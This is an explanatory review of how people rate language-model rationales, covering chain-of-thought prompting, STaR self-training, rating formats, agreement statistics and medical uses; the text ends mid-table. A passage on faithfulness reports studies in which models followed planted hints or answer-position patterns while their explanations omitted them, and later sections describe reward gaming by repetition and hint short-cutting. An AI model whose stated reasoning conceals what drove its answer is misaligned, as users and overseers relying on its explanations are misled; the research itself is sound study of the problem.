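# How people judge machine-written rationales: criteria in commonsense and specialist domains

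## What a machine-written rationale is and how people rate one

A rationale, also called a free-text explanation, is text that a language model writes to give reasons for its answer to a question. The people who rate rationales have ranged from paid online workers to physicians and lawyers. Researchers have asked them whether the reasons support the answer, whether they are true, whether they help anyone, and sometimes whether they show how the model works. A rationale can score high on one of these criteria and low on another, so it matters which question a study asked its raters.

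*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a short example. The question, from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, is "Sammy wanted to go to where the people were. Where might he go?" The options are a race track, populated areas, a desert, an apartment and a roadblock. The reasoning is that Sammy needs a place with many people, and of the five options only populated areas have many. This leads to the gold answer, the one the dataset marks as correct.

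Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples of this sort into the prompt, and the model then wrote reasoning in the same style for new questions. They called this step-by-step reasoning a chain of thought. It comes before the final answer, whereas explanations in earlier work usually came after it. The order affected accuracy on grade-school maths problems. When the examples placed the reasoning after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning.

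Self-rationalisation is the wider term for one model producing both an answer and a rationale for it. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, had models write the answer, then "because", then the explanation. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023), models write the rationale first. The similarly named "rationalization" is a step in the training method STaR in which the model sees the correct answer and writes a rationale that leads to it.

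Older papers use "rationale" in another sense, to mean highlights, which are words picked out of the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations and sorts them into highlights, free text, and structured explanations, which follow set rules of form. Commonsense questions usually need facts that they don't mention, and free text can include those facts.

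### Four questions for a rater

The simplest criterion is justification, meaning whether the text supports the answer. Marasović and colleagues asked raters, "Does the explanation justify the answer?" Raters take the answer as given, so a rationale for a wrong answer can score well. The study excluded this case by collecting ratings only for answers the model got right. The Sammy rationale meets the criterion because, if the other four places lack people, "populated areas" is the only answer left.

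The rationale does less well on truth, because a race track has many people on race day. A rater judging whether the rationale supports the answer and another judging whether it is true could therefore score it differently without either being careless. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) checked a model's reasoning on 50 CommonsenseQA questions it had answered correctly and found an incorrect chain of thought in 11. In a similar check on grade-school maths, with a different model, Wei and colleagues found only two such cases in 50. Both models are long out of date, but the checks show that a right answer does not guarantee right reasons.

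A rationale's usefulness depends as much on the reader as on the text. Wiegreffe and Marasović borrow a definition of explanation as someone explaining something to someone, and the person receiving the explanation varies. An adult who knows the word "populated" learns almost nothing from the Sammy rationale, but a person learning English might find it useful. Researchers can test a rationale's human utility, meaning whether it turns a reader's wrong answer into a right one. They can also ask whether its register (vocabulary, tone and level of detail) suits the reader and the setting.

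A researcher might also want to know whether the rationale reflects how the model reached its answer. The rationale reads the same whether the model ruled out four of the options or only matched "people" with "populated".

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. People can report whether an explanation convinces them but not whether it is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Their example of a harmful case is a judge who sees a prediction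 that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made that prediction.

A rationale can be useful even if it has no connection with the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking explanations and would do better at their task.

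The argument applies to people who only read an explanation. Someone who can also change the input and see how the answer responds is better placed to judge whether the explanation is faithful, and many tests of faithfulness work this way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects the results. In one experiment, researchers arranged multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on the new question, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern. In another, researchers planted an answer in the prompt. Models usually gave that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

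Researchers disagree about how to interpret such omissions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation in ordinary language is compressed, so one that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Barez and colleagues note this caution but hold that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is a dangerous risk. Nobody can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

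Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested readers more directly in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took reasoning that two models had written for grade-school maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new sentence differed in meaning, the deleted one had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In one item, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential sentence was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, though most readers would presumably choose the earlier sentence that gives the 60-metre figure. The result makes it hard to assume that people could judge a whole rationale well, but the test did not measure that, because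 it covered only links between sentences in easy problems.

Replacing human raters with an LLM judge (a language model that does the rating) does not remove the difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two self-checking steps in one chain of thought that look equally important. One left the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Capable judges identified the steps that mattered better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best performance the data allowed.

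One weakness of plausibility ratings is that a rationale can change the rater's view of the answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against answers to 100 commonsense questions. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for "bedroom" because a bedroom is private, and against it because many people share one. Arguments in favour raised the average plausibility rating of wrong answers by almost half a point on a five-point scale. They lowered the average rating of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44 on the two datasets, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so the comparison is not of the same people before and after reading an argument.

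As a partial safeguard, Marasović and colleagues had raters first choose the answer themselves and did not let them submit ratings if they chose wrongly. They had to drop this step for the commonsense dataset because they could not teach crowdworkers well enough to pick the most likely answer from several likely ones.

### Rating formats

In a ranking, the rater puts several rationales for the same question in order. Raters don't need a shared idea of what a good rationale looks like, and the method is sensitive to small differences. But it gives only an order, so the top rationale may still be poor, and the gap between first and second place may be small or large.

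A head-to-head choice between two texts has the same limit. The result also depends on which other texts the rater sees. Marasović and colleagues had raters judge each model separately so that a better model's explanations would not lower the scores of a worse one. Forced choices are also difficult when the texts are similar. Before their main study, Palta and colleagues asked four people to pick the best of four models' rationales, and the raters found it hard for this reason.

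A Likert scale has a fixed set of labelled points, such as the five that Palta and colleagues used, from "impossible" to "very likely". Raters can give every item a low score, which they cannot do when ranking. But an average score can hide how the ratings were distributed. Marasović and colleagues turned "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no" into 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and explanations from GPT-3 averaged about 51%. Ratings split evenly between "yes" and "no" would average close to that, and so would ratings split evenly between "weak yes" and "weak no". The same raters gave human-written explanations an average of 76%, so 100% was not a realistic standard.

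Acceptability, a yes-or-no verdict on the whole explanation, gives a percentage that is easy to understand, but it does not show how much raters approve of an explanation or why they reject one. To learn why, researchers have to ask about each criterion separately, as a later study did with seven criteria for explanations by GPT-3.

Error marking goes through the text step by step and can show where the reasoning failed, though a text with no wrong steps can still be useless to its reader. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 31 of 50 wrong answers on CommonsenseQA came with a commonsense mistake and 14 with a logical one. Some steps are harder to mark than others. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) gives an example of a plainly incoherent step, which adds 42 to 16 when nothing earlier explains the 42. But one team of annotators counted "A part of something is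 present in that something" as a necessary step and another did not. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends checking steps with software where possible, as with arithmetic or formal proof, rather than judging their plausibility.

A rubric is a written list of criteria with the scores each can receive. For factuality, the rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) gives 5 when every statement is accurate and grounded in the problem, 3 when there are some errors or unsupported claims, and 1 when the errors are major. Descriptions like these give raters a common standard that outsiders can inspect. However, a rubric omits any fault that nobody thought to list, and a total score can hide one serious fault among several good marks.

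### Agreement between raters

Studies usually have more than one person rate the same items and report inter-annotator agreement, meaning how far the raters gave the same item the same rating. The raw percentage is a poor guide, because two people will sometimes agree by chance, and will do so more often when one rating is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

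Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each used each rating. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Suppose two raters each accept 85 of 100 rationales and agree on 80. Then both accept 75, both reject 5, and they disagree on the other 20. By chance they would both accept 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of the rationales and both reject 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.745. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.055 / 0.255, or about 0.22.

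Kappa is far below the 80% agreement because each rater rejected 15 rationales and only five were the same ones. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, consider low values of this kind justified. Reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and two people who accepted nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. A low kappa does not show that the raters were wrong about the 75 rationales they both accepted. It is likely whenever a model writes mostly acceptable rationales and raters disagree about which few are bad.

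Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement. It pools the ratings of any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing, and can count a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Bennett's S assumes that every category is equally likely by chance, so p_e is one divided by the number of categories. In the example, alpha is also about 0.22, while S is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. Adding a third option that neither rater ever used would raise S to 0.70. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the study names the statistic. Marasović and colleagues had three raters per item and used Fleiss' kappa, which is related to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters.

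Researchers have not settled on a threshold for good agreement, and Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art". On a scale common in medicine, values between 0.2 and 0.4 count as "fair". Many language researchers follow a stricter convention, which requires 0.8 for good reliability and at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions.

They also warn that raters can agree because they share a prejudice. For example, in the experiment by Levy and colleagues, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence on 25 of the 50 questions, far more than chance would produce, but that sentence was the right one only 40% of the time.

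## Crowdworkers rank rationales from STaR

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is a method of training a language model on rationales it wrote itself. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed it because paying people to write thousands of rationales is expensive. They mainly measured accuracy, but also ran a small study in which crowdworkers ranked the model's rationales. The workers judged only how well each rationale justified an answer the researchers had fixed in advance. The model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters and is long out of date.

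### The training loop

The method needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with gold answers, and a few worked examples with rationales. For CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues had 9,741 training questions and ten worked examples, which they adapted from those of Wei and colleagues. The question about Sammy is one of the ten. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, and writes a rationale followed by an answer. It does this for every training question.
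2. The researchers keep each rationale that leads to the gold answer and discard the rest.
3. For the questions that the model got wrong, they add a hint by writing "CORRECT" next to the gold answer, and the model tries again. This is the step called rationalization. They keep the new rationale if it ends in the gold answer, and remove the hint, so that in the training data the model seems to have found the answer unaided.
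4. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on all the rationales they kept. They start from the original model every time, not from the latest version, to avoid overfitting.
5. The newly trained model writes the rationales for the next round. The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

Without the hints, the model learns nothing from questions it can't yet answer, so it stops improving once it fails to solve any new ones. When the hint gives it the correct answer, it can reason backwards from that answer.

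Zelikman and colleagues describe the loop as an approximation to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The quantity to maximise is

J = Σ_i E[1(ŷ_i = y_i)]

Here y_i is the gold answer to question i and ŷ_i is the model's answer. The term 1(ŷ_i = y_i) is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't, and E is the average over the rationales and answers the model might write. The rationale affects the reward only through the answer that follows it.

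The full STaR method answered 72.5% of CommonsenseQA's development questions correctly, and 68.8% without the hints. GPT-J scored 36.6% with only the worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% when trained directly on the answers. A GPT-3 model about 30 times larger than GPT-J, also trained directly on the answers, scored 73.0%.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes Quiet-STaR, a successor to STaR in which the model generates short internal rationales alongside each piece of text it predicts. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main baseline for training in rounds, and describes how selecting for accuracy often makes the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

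### What gets through the filter

The filter checks only the answer. CommonsenseQA has five options, so a model that guesses will be right about 20% of the time, whatever rationale it wrote. Simple shortcuts, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, raise this to about 30%.

Lucky guesses could account for many of the rationales that pass the filter. Suppose that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the five choices at random. To score 36.6%, as GPT-J did before training, it would have to know about 21% of the answers and guess another 16% correctly. About 43% of the rationales that passed the filter would then come from lucky guesses. At 68.8% accuracy, the share would be about 11%. These estimates are rough because real models don't always either know an answer or guess at random.

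Hints also produce some rationales that are hard to defend. One question asked which state has Blue Ridge mountains that people call Blue Mountain. With "Pennsylvania" marked as correct, the untrained model wrote that the answer must be a state with mountains, and then gave Pennsylvania. Zelikman and colleagues note that some of these rationales look more like filling in a template than reasoning. They also warn that the loop will strengthen any bias that helps with the dataset, and that hints can lead the model to give biased answers it would not otherwise have given.

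The filter worked better in the arithmetic experiments, because a mistake in the working almost always led to a wrong sum. It was less reliable on grade-school maths problems. When the trained model's solution had far fewer steps than the reference solution, it had typically reached the right answer by accident. Sampling more varied rationales instead of using hints produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. Yes-or-no questions are particularly difficult because half of all guesses pass. The paper leaves open how to filter out bad reasoning in such cases.

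### The ranking study

For the human study, Zelikman and colleagues picked 50 questions at random from those that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The trained model was the version without hints, so the rankings don't apply directly to the version with hints, which scored 72.5%. Each question came with three rationales in random order, written by the untrained model, the trained model and a person. Twenty workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, each ranked the rationales for ten questions from best to worst by how well they justified the correct answer.

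The instructions told workers to accept the answer letter even if another option seemed more reasonable or the letter did not match the words before it. One question was about hikers who carried a filtering straw because they were worried about germs. The gold answer was "water", but the untrained model's rationale ended with "filtering straw" next to the letter for water. Workers had to treat that answer as correct and judge the rest of the rationale.

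Workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the untrained model's (p = .039) and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human-written one (p < .001). The paper doesn't give the counts behind these figures, but they can be reconstructed from the total of 200 rankings (20 workers with 10 questions each). A split of 113 to 87 gives a ratio of 1.30, and a split of 127 to 73 gives 1.74.

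The reported p-value supports this reading. If workers had no preference, the chance of 113 or more of 200 rankings favouring STaR would be about .039 (one-sided binomial test). If "30% more likely" had meant a lead of 30 percentage points, the split would have been 130 to 70 and the p-value far below .001.

On these numbers, the STaR rationale beat the untrained model's in about 56% of comparisons. A two-sided test, which also allows for a difference in the other direction, gives a p-value of about .08, above the usual threshold of .05. Both tests assume that the 200 rankings are independent, but they aren't, because each worker supplied ten of them and a worker who likes longer rationales will tend to favour the same model. About four workers also ranked the rationales for each question. Even a correlation of 0.05 between rankings by the same worker would push the one-sided p-value above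 .05. The preference for STaR rationales over human ones is much larger and would still be significant after correcting for this.

The published items may help explain why workers preferred STaR's rationales to the untrained model's. In about a dozen of the 50 items, the untrained model's rationale gave no reason for its answer. For a question about the opposite of remembering, the rationale was only that the answer must be the opposite of remembering and that the answer is forgetting. Only one STaR rationale, for a question about skiing, has this fault. A worker could reasonably rank almost any relevant sentence above a rationale that gives no reason.

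But some of the sentences that STaR added are not good reasons. One question asked what has not happened to ships if the sun comes out during a storm, and the rationale for "bottom out" was that the sun is a source of energy. In other items, the model seems to have copied the wording of a worked example about divorce, which begins by looking for "a feeling which would cause someone" to act. It described forgetting as a feeling that would cause someone not to remember.

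### Why beating the human rationales means little

The human rationales came from CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), a dataset introduced in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote the explanations, with only one worker explaining each answer. Automatic checks required at least four words and blocked explanations copied straight from the question or the options. The researchers also collected new explanations to replace formulaic ones such as "this is the only option that is correct", but acknowledged that many explanations remained noisy.

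Zelikman and colleagues found worse problems. In the newer version of the dataset, the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears more than 400 times and "This word was most relevant" more than 150 times. They used the older version where they could, but raters still saw both sentences, one as the human explanation of why fungus grows in caves and the other as the reason for choosing a humidifier. The human explanation for "forgetting" was "Health complications", and one about Pokémon cards was an ungrammatical string of words in capital letters.

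Roughly ten of the 50 human rationales are empty, unintelligible or off the subject, though this count is a matter of judgement. If each question received four rankings and every worker ranked the STaR rationale above these ten, those questions would account for 40 of STaR's 127 wins in the reconstruction. The rankings for the other 40 questions would then split 87 to 73, which could easily be chance. A fairly small number of bad explanations could therefore produce most of STaR's lead.

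Zelikman and colleagues wrote that the result "speaks to the difficulty of eliciting high-quality rationales", and did not claim that their model explained things as well as people do. They report no comparison between the untrained model's rationales and the human ones. If crowdworkers also preferred the untrained model's rationales, the result would reflect CoS-E more than STaR. Marasović and colleagues had already left CoS-E out of their main benchmark because they considered it too noisy, although researchers later compared its human rationales with GPT-3's.

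### Right answers with poor reasons

In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues describe six kinds of faulty rationale from their CommonsenseQA experiments. The final answer is correct in all the examples.

| Failure | Question and gold answer | Reason the model gave |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | What might someone get from learning about science? Increased knowledge | Learning about science would increase knowledge |
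| Begging the question | A singer's foot caught on a wire, and he had a small what? Stumble | The answer must be something that would make the singer stumble |
| No reason given | Where can one gain knowledge, other than school or text? Meeting | None |
| Assertion about an individual | James loved climbing. What might he feel from heights? Exhilaration | James would feel exhilaration from heights |
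| Red herring | A squirrel ran home. What is the small dog likely to be barking up? Tree | Squirrels are not small dogs |
| Hint short-cutting | Billy waited with coffee for his wife to arrive from France. Where might he have been? Train station | An airport is a place where people can wait for flights |

The circular rationale about science restates the question with the answer filled in, without explaining why learning about science has that effect. The singer example has the same fault in a stronger form. The question doesn't mention stumbling, but the rationale's first sentence makes it a requirement before giving any argument for it.

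Nobody can know whether the sentence about James is true. Zelikman and colleagues consider a general claim more convincing, such as that people typically feel exhilaration from heights, because a reader can check it against experience and then apply it to James. They criticize the squirrel rationale for omitting the useful fact that squirrels often live in trees. A rater who checked only the facts would find nothing wrong with it, since squirrels are not small dogs.

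Hint short-cutting appeared when the researchers included some examples with hints in the training data so that the model would keep its ability to use them. The model apparently learned that the marked option was always right. In Billy's case, its reasoning supports "airport", another option, but it answered "train station". The filter would accept this rationale because it doesn't compare the reasoning with the answer. A human rater could easily spot the contradiction, though the instructions about answer letters might lead some workers to overlook it.

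### The carotid artery question

One of the 50 questions in the ranking study was medical. It asked where the carotid, a main artery, is susceptible to damage, and the options were neck, face, busy city, torso and human body. The gold answer was "neck". All three rationales ended with that answer, and before it they ran roughly as follows:

- Untrained model: the answer must be a place where the carotid artery is susceptible to damage, and the artery is in the neck.
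- STaR: the answer must be a place where the carotid is susceptible to damage, and it is susceptible to damage in the neck.
- Human: the artery is in the neck.

The STaR rationale is circular, because its only support for the answer is the answer itself. The other two support the answer with a fact of anatomy that a reader could look up. They contain the same information, so a worker has little basis for ranking one above the other, though the task required it. On justification alone, the STaR rationale should probably come last. The paper reports only totals across all the questions, so we can't tell whether workers ranked it last.

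Even the better rationales give only the artery's location, which doesn't show that it is easy to damage there. A fuller answer would mention that the carotid runs close to the surface of the neck, where a blow or a cut can reach it, and that fatty deposits tend to build up where it divides. "Damage" could refer to either problem, and none of the three rationales specifies which. They also don't rule out "human body", which is true as well, since the neck is part of the body.

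Workers ranked the rationales without being asked whether the statements were true or whether important information was missing. A worker who knew no anatomy could still rank them by how much each read like an argument. This may not matter much for a quiz about everyday knowledge, but someone with a neck injury would need to know that the artery supplies the brain and that damage to it can cause a stroke. All three rationales omit this, so comparing them could not reveal the omission.

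### Human ratings of related models

Rajani and colleagues used a different test for CAGE, a system they trained on the CoS-E explanations. CAGE writes an explanation for a CommonsenseQA question, and a separate classifier then uses it to choose an answer. For 400 examples, workers saw an explanation without the question and guessed which option it supported. Their guesses matched the model's answer 42% of the time with CAGE's explanations, and the human's answer 52% of the time with human explanations. Most of the paper's experiments used a version of CommonsenseQA with three options, where random guessing would match about 33% of the time.

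CAGE normally writes its explanation before an answer is chosen. A variant was given the answer first, as in STaR's rationalization step, and workers again scored 42%.

The test measures whether an explanation is enough to identify an answer, which is easier if the explanation names it. In CoS-E, 58% of the human explanations contain the gold answer. But a sensible explanation can fail because it depends on the question. To explain why knitting brings relaxation, one person wrote that you are focusing on a repetitive task. A reader who doesn't know the question is about knitting would have trouble identifying the answer from that. A classifier trained on the human explanations chose the gold answer 84.5% of the time without the question, so it may have picked up patterns in the explanations that human readers did not.

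In the ratings by Marasović and colleagues, a model that answered more questions correctly than GPT-3 scored lower on its explanations. One of their datasets, ECQA, consists of newer human explanations for CommonsenseQA questions. A model with about 3 billion parameters answered 65.9% of these questions correctly, and GPT-3 answered 60.6%. For explanations of correct answers, the smaller model averaged 34.2 out of 100 and GPT-3 averaged 45.1. Human explanations averaged 70.9.

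Agreement on GPT-3's explanations for this dataset was very low, with a kappa of 0.12. It was between 0.32 and 0.38 for the smaller models, perhaps because raters find it easier to agree about explanations that are plainly bad. Three people who rated the same explanation of a commonsense answer often disagreed, and Zelikman and colleagues report no agreement figure for their rankings of similar material.

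Averages also hid differences between kinds of question. In a dataset of social media posts, GPT-3's explanations scored 72.7 overall, but 52.6 for offensive posts, which need a real explanation, and 92.7 for posts that were not offensive. The score for the latter was high mostly because the model had learned one stock sentence stating that the post implied nothing offensive.

*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* comes closest to a direct test of STaR's filter. It introduces MaRio, a method that rewards a small model for its rationales as well as its answers. One reward, called consistency, is an automatic version of the question about justification:

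consistency = P(gold answer | question, rationale) − P(gold answer | question)

Two other models supply these probabilities, one with the rationale in its input and one without it. The score is positive if the rationale makes the gold answer more likely. There are also rewards for plausibility, lack of repetition and a correct final answer.

The researchers compared MaRio with a variant of STaR that filters on the answer alone. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the two were almost equally accurate, at 66.06% and 65.86%. Three workers compared the rationales for each question. Most of them preferred MaRio's for 69.65% of the questions and the STaR variant's for 22.88%. Two models can therefore have nearly the same accuracy, which is all that STaR's filter checks, and still write rationales that people rate very differently. The variant used a much smaller model than GPT-J and had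 no hint step, so the result is evidence about the filter more than about STaR as a whole.

MaRio also beat a model trained only to imitate GPT-3's rationales. Workers preferred only MaRio's rationale in 66.6% to 83.15% of cases, depending on the dataset. Rewarding rationales directly also caused problems. When the researchers tried an automatic reward for factual accuracy, the model raised its score by repeating itself. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote twice that the snow leopard is a cat. Adding a reward for varied wording led to incomplete rationales instead. *ZARA* (2023), which also trains small models on their own output, relies on an automatic estimate of plausibility and checks it against people's ratings of explanations.

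### STaR-style training in medicine

No published study appears to have trained a medical model with the full STaR loop and then had clinicians rate the quality of its rationales, though several come close.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedi*, trained a model to predict hospital patients' outcomes, such as whether they would return within 15 days of discharge. When the model was wrong, they showed it the actual outcome as a hint and asked for several new rationales, discarding any that mentioned the hint. They also trained the model on pairs of right and wrong answers to teach it to prefer the right ones. ReMedi predicted readmission with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for plain STaR, on data divided equally between patients who returned and patients who did not. The gap fits the earlier warning about yes-or-no questions, although Cao and colleagues attribute it mainly to ReMedi's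 better use of difficult cases.

Their human check covered 40 cases of each outcome and tested only whether the rationale pointed to the same prediction as the final answer. ReMedi's rationales did so 92.5% of the time. This test would catch a contradiction like the one about Billy and the airport, but not a medical error that happened to support the prediction. Cao and colleagues explain that few medical experts were available, and leave clinical correctness to future work.

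Hints may be riskier for predicting hospital readmission than for a commonsense quiz. Readmission depends partly on events after discharge that no record could contain. A model given the outcome can still draw an explanation from the record, and that explanation may look sound even if the outcome was unpredictable.

Other medical projects have adapted parts of the loop. *Learning to explain is a good biomedical few-shot learner* combines self-training with a filter that discards explanations judged false. In *RareDxR1* (2026), a model that misses a rare-disease diagnosis tries again with retrieved medical knowledge and suggestions from other models. *MedCEG* (2025) reports that 1,000 filtered rationales covered, on average, about 82% of the evidence in the original case reports, but a language model did the checking.

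Some evidence suggests that rewarding only the answer causes the same problem in medicine. *Clinical-R1* (2025) reports that a model trained mainly on final answers made fewer errors of some kinds but still dismissed alternative diagnoses in generic terms, without tying its claims to the patient. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) cites earlier work which found that GPT-4 could reach a correct diagnosis through incorrect reasoning in up to a third of clinical scenarios.

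*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned clinical guidelines into small computer programs and used them to produce training questions with known answers for a medical model. Physicians preferred the trained model's rationales for faithfulness, validity, completeness and clarity. Unlike STaR, *MedGuideX* did not train a model on its own filtered rationales, so the result doesn't test STaR. High ratings also wouldn't show whether the rationales make good training data, since well-rated rationales can harm a model that learns from them.

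*Think Before You Locate* (2026), which concerns finding abnormalities in medical images, comes closest to an expert check of STaR's filter. A model wrote a rationale and marked a location, and the researchers discarded the rationale if the location did not match the known target. They retried failures by dividing the input differently instead of giving the answer as a hint. One medical expert then reviewed 2,000 of the remaining rationales for clinical plausibility, consistency with the images and task, and agreement with the target, and accepted 1,965 (98.25%). The paper cautions that a review by one person is not validation by multiple specialists. Agreement between raters also cannot be measured with only one rater.

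## Seven criteria for explanations written by GPT-3

The STaR rankings showed which rationales crowdworkers preferred but not why, and the human explanations in that comparison were poor. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) addressed both problems by comparing GPT-3's explanations with three sets of human ones and having raters judge each explanation on seven criteria. Their version of GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters and no training in following instructions, so the scores are out of date, but later studies still use many of the criteria.

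The study covered two tasks, CommonsenseQA and natural language inference. In natural language inference, a reader decides whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. The inference questions came from the SNLI dataset. In one of them, the premise describes a man in an oven mitt who is about to cook some meat, and the hypothesis is that a man is cooking something to eat. The gold answer is that the hypothesis is true. GPT-3 explained that people usually cook to prepare food to eat.

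Wiegreffe and colleagues picked 250 test questions at random for each task. GPT-3's prompt contained 8 to 24 examples, each with a question, its gold answer and an explanation. The prompt ended with a new question and its gold answer, so the model only had to write the explanation.

### Why raters saw the gold answer

Raters also saw the gold answer, because in pilot studies the researchers had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it explained. Marasović and colleagues instead rated only explanations for questions that the model got right. This may make the model look better than it is, because those questions may be the easiest to explain. Wiegreffe and colleagues could use a random sample because they fixed the answer in advance.

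The researchers instructed raters to treat the gold answer as correct even if they disagreed with it. To make this easier, they hid the other options, since some CommonsenseQA questions have more than one defensible answer. But this meant raters couldn't tell whether an explanation ruled those options out.

### The human explanations decide the result

In each head-to-head comparison, three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers chose which of two explanations better explained the answer, or called them equally good or equally bad. The human explanations for CommonsenseQA came from CoS-E, which has many empty and ungrammatical entries, and from ECQA.

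In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues say that an explanation in ECQA, the dataset they created, should include all the reasoning that the answer needs, show why the other options are worse, leave out anything redundant, and read as coherent prose. Annotators at a private firm saw all five options, wrote facts for the right answer and against each wrong one, and then combined these facts into a paragraph.

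For a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be, the gold answer is "air" and the CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA explanation describes a frisbee as a disc designed to skim through the air, and adds that it can be outside or in a park at any time and reaches the other places only after play. ECQA explanations average about 50 words, and CoS-E explanations average seven. When three judges compared the two sets on 100 questions, they rated ECQA better overall in 92% of cases and CoS-E better in 0.3%.

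For SNLI, the human explanations came from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), in which crowdworkers explained the gold answers. According to *NILE* (2020), workers first highlighted words in the two sentences that could explain the answer, then used those words in an explanation.

Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the comparisons twice. The first time, they took the worked examples in GPT-3's prompt from the relevant human dataset. The second time, they used explanations they had written themselves, 115 in total.

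| Human explanations | Crowdworkers' examples in the prompt | Researchers' examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | GPT-3 44.8%, human 20.3%, tie 34.9% | GPT-3 78.9%, human 7.2%, tie 13.9% |
| ECQA | GPT-3 34.4%, human 52.7%, tie 12.9% | GPT-3 45.7%, human 44.5%, tie 9.7% |
| e-SNLI | GPT-3 24.8%, human 63.6%, tie 11.6% | GPT-3 40.7%, human 49.6%, tie 9.7% |

People preferred the explanations GPT-3 wrote with the researchers' examples to those in CoS-E by 72 percentage points, and to those in ECQA by one. The model and the questions were the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes from the human-written explanations. A researcher who had used only CoS-E could have reported that people much prefer GPT-3's explanations to human ones, but with only e-SNLI would have reported that people prefer the human ones.

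The human explanations also affected the results in the first column because GPT-3 imitated them. With CoS-E examples in its prompt, it reproduced that dataset's recurring phrase about rivers flowing "trough" valleys. Better examples improved GPT-3's explanations on all three datasets. When workers compared its two sets of explanations directly, they preferred the ones based on the researchers' examples by 79.6% to 6.9% for CoS-E and by 42.4% to 30.8% for e-SNLI.

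An explanation could win a comparison without giving much of a reason for the answer. One question asked about the result of applying for a job, and the gold answer was "being employed". GPT-3 wrote that applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome. This restates the question with the answer filled in and adds a remark that doesn't support it. The ECQA explanation mentioned that an interview comes between applying and being employed, yet two of the three workers preferred GPT-3's explanation. All three preferred GPT-3's to the CoS-E explanation, which was "being employed applying for job".

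### The seven questions

To find out what raters liked, Wiegreffe and colleagues had three workers judge each explanation without comparing it to another. Workers first saw only the explanation and answered the questions about truth and grammar. They then saw the question and the gold answer, and judged how well the explanation accounted for the answer.

| Criterion | Question to the rater | Possible answers | Correlation with acceptability |
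|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | How factual is this statement? | General if the rater can give any verdict on its truth; not general if the rater needs more information | 0.25 |
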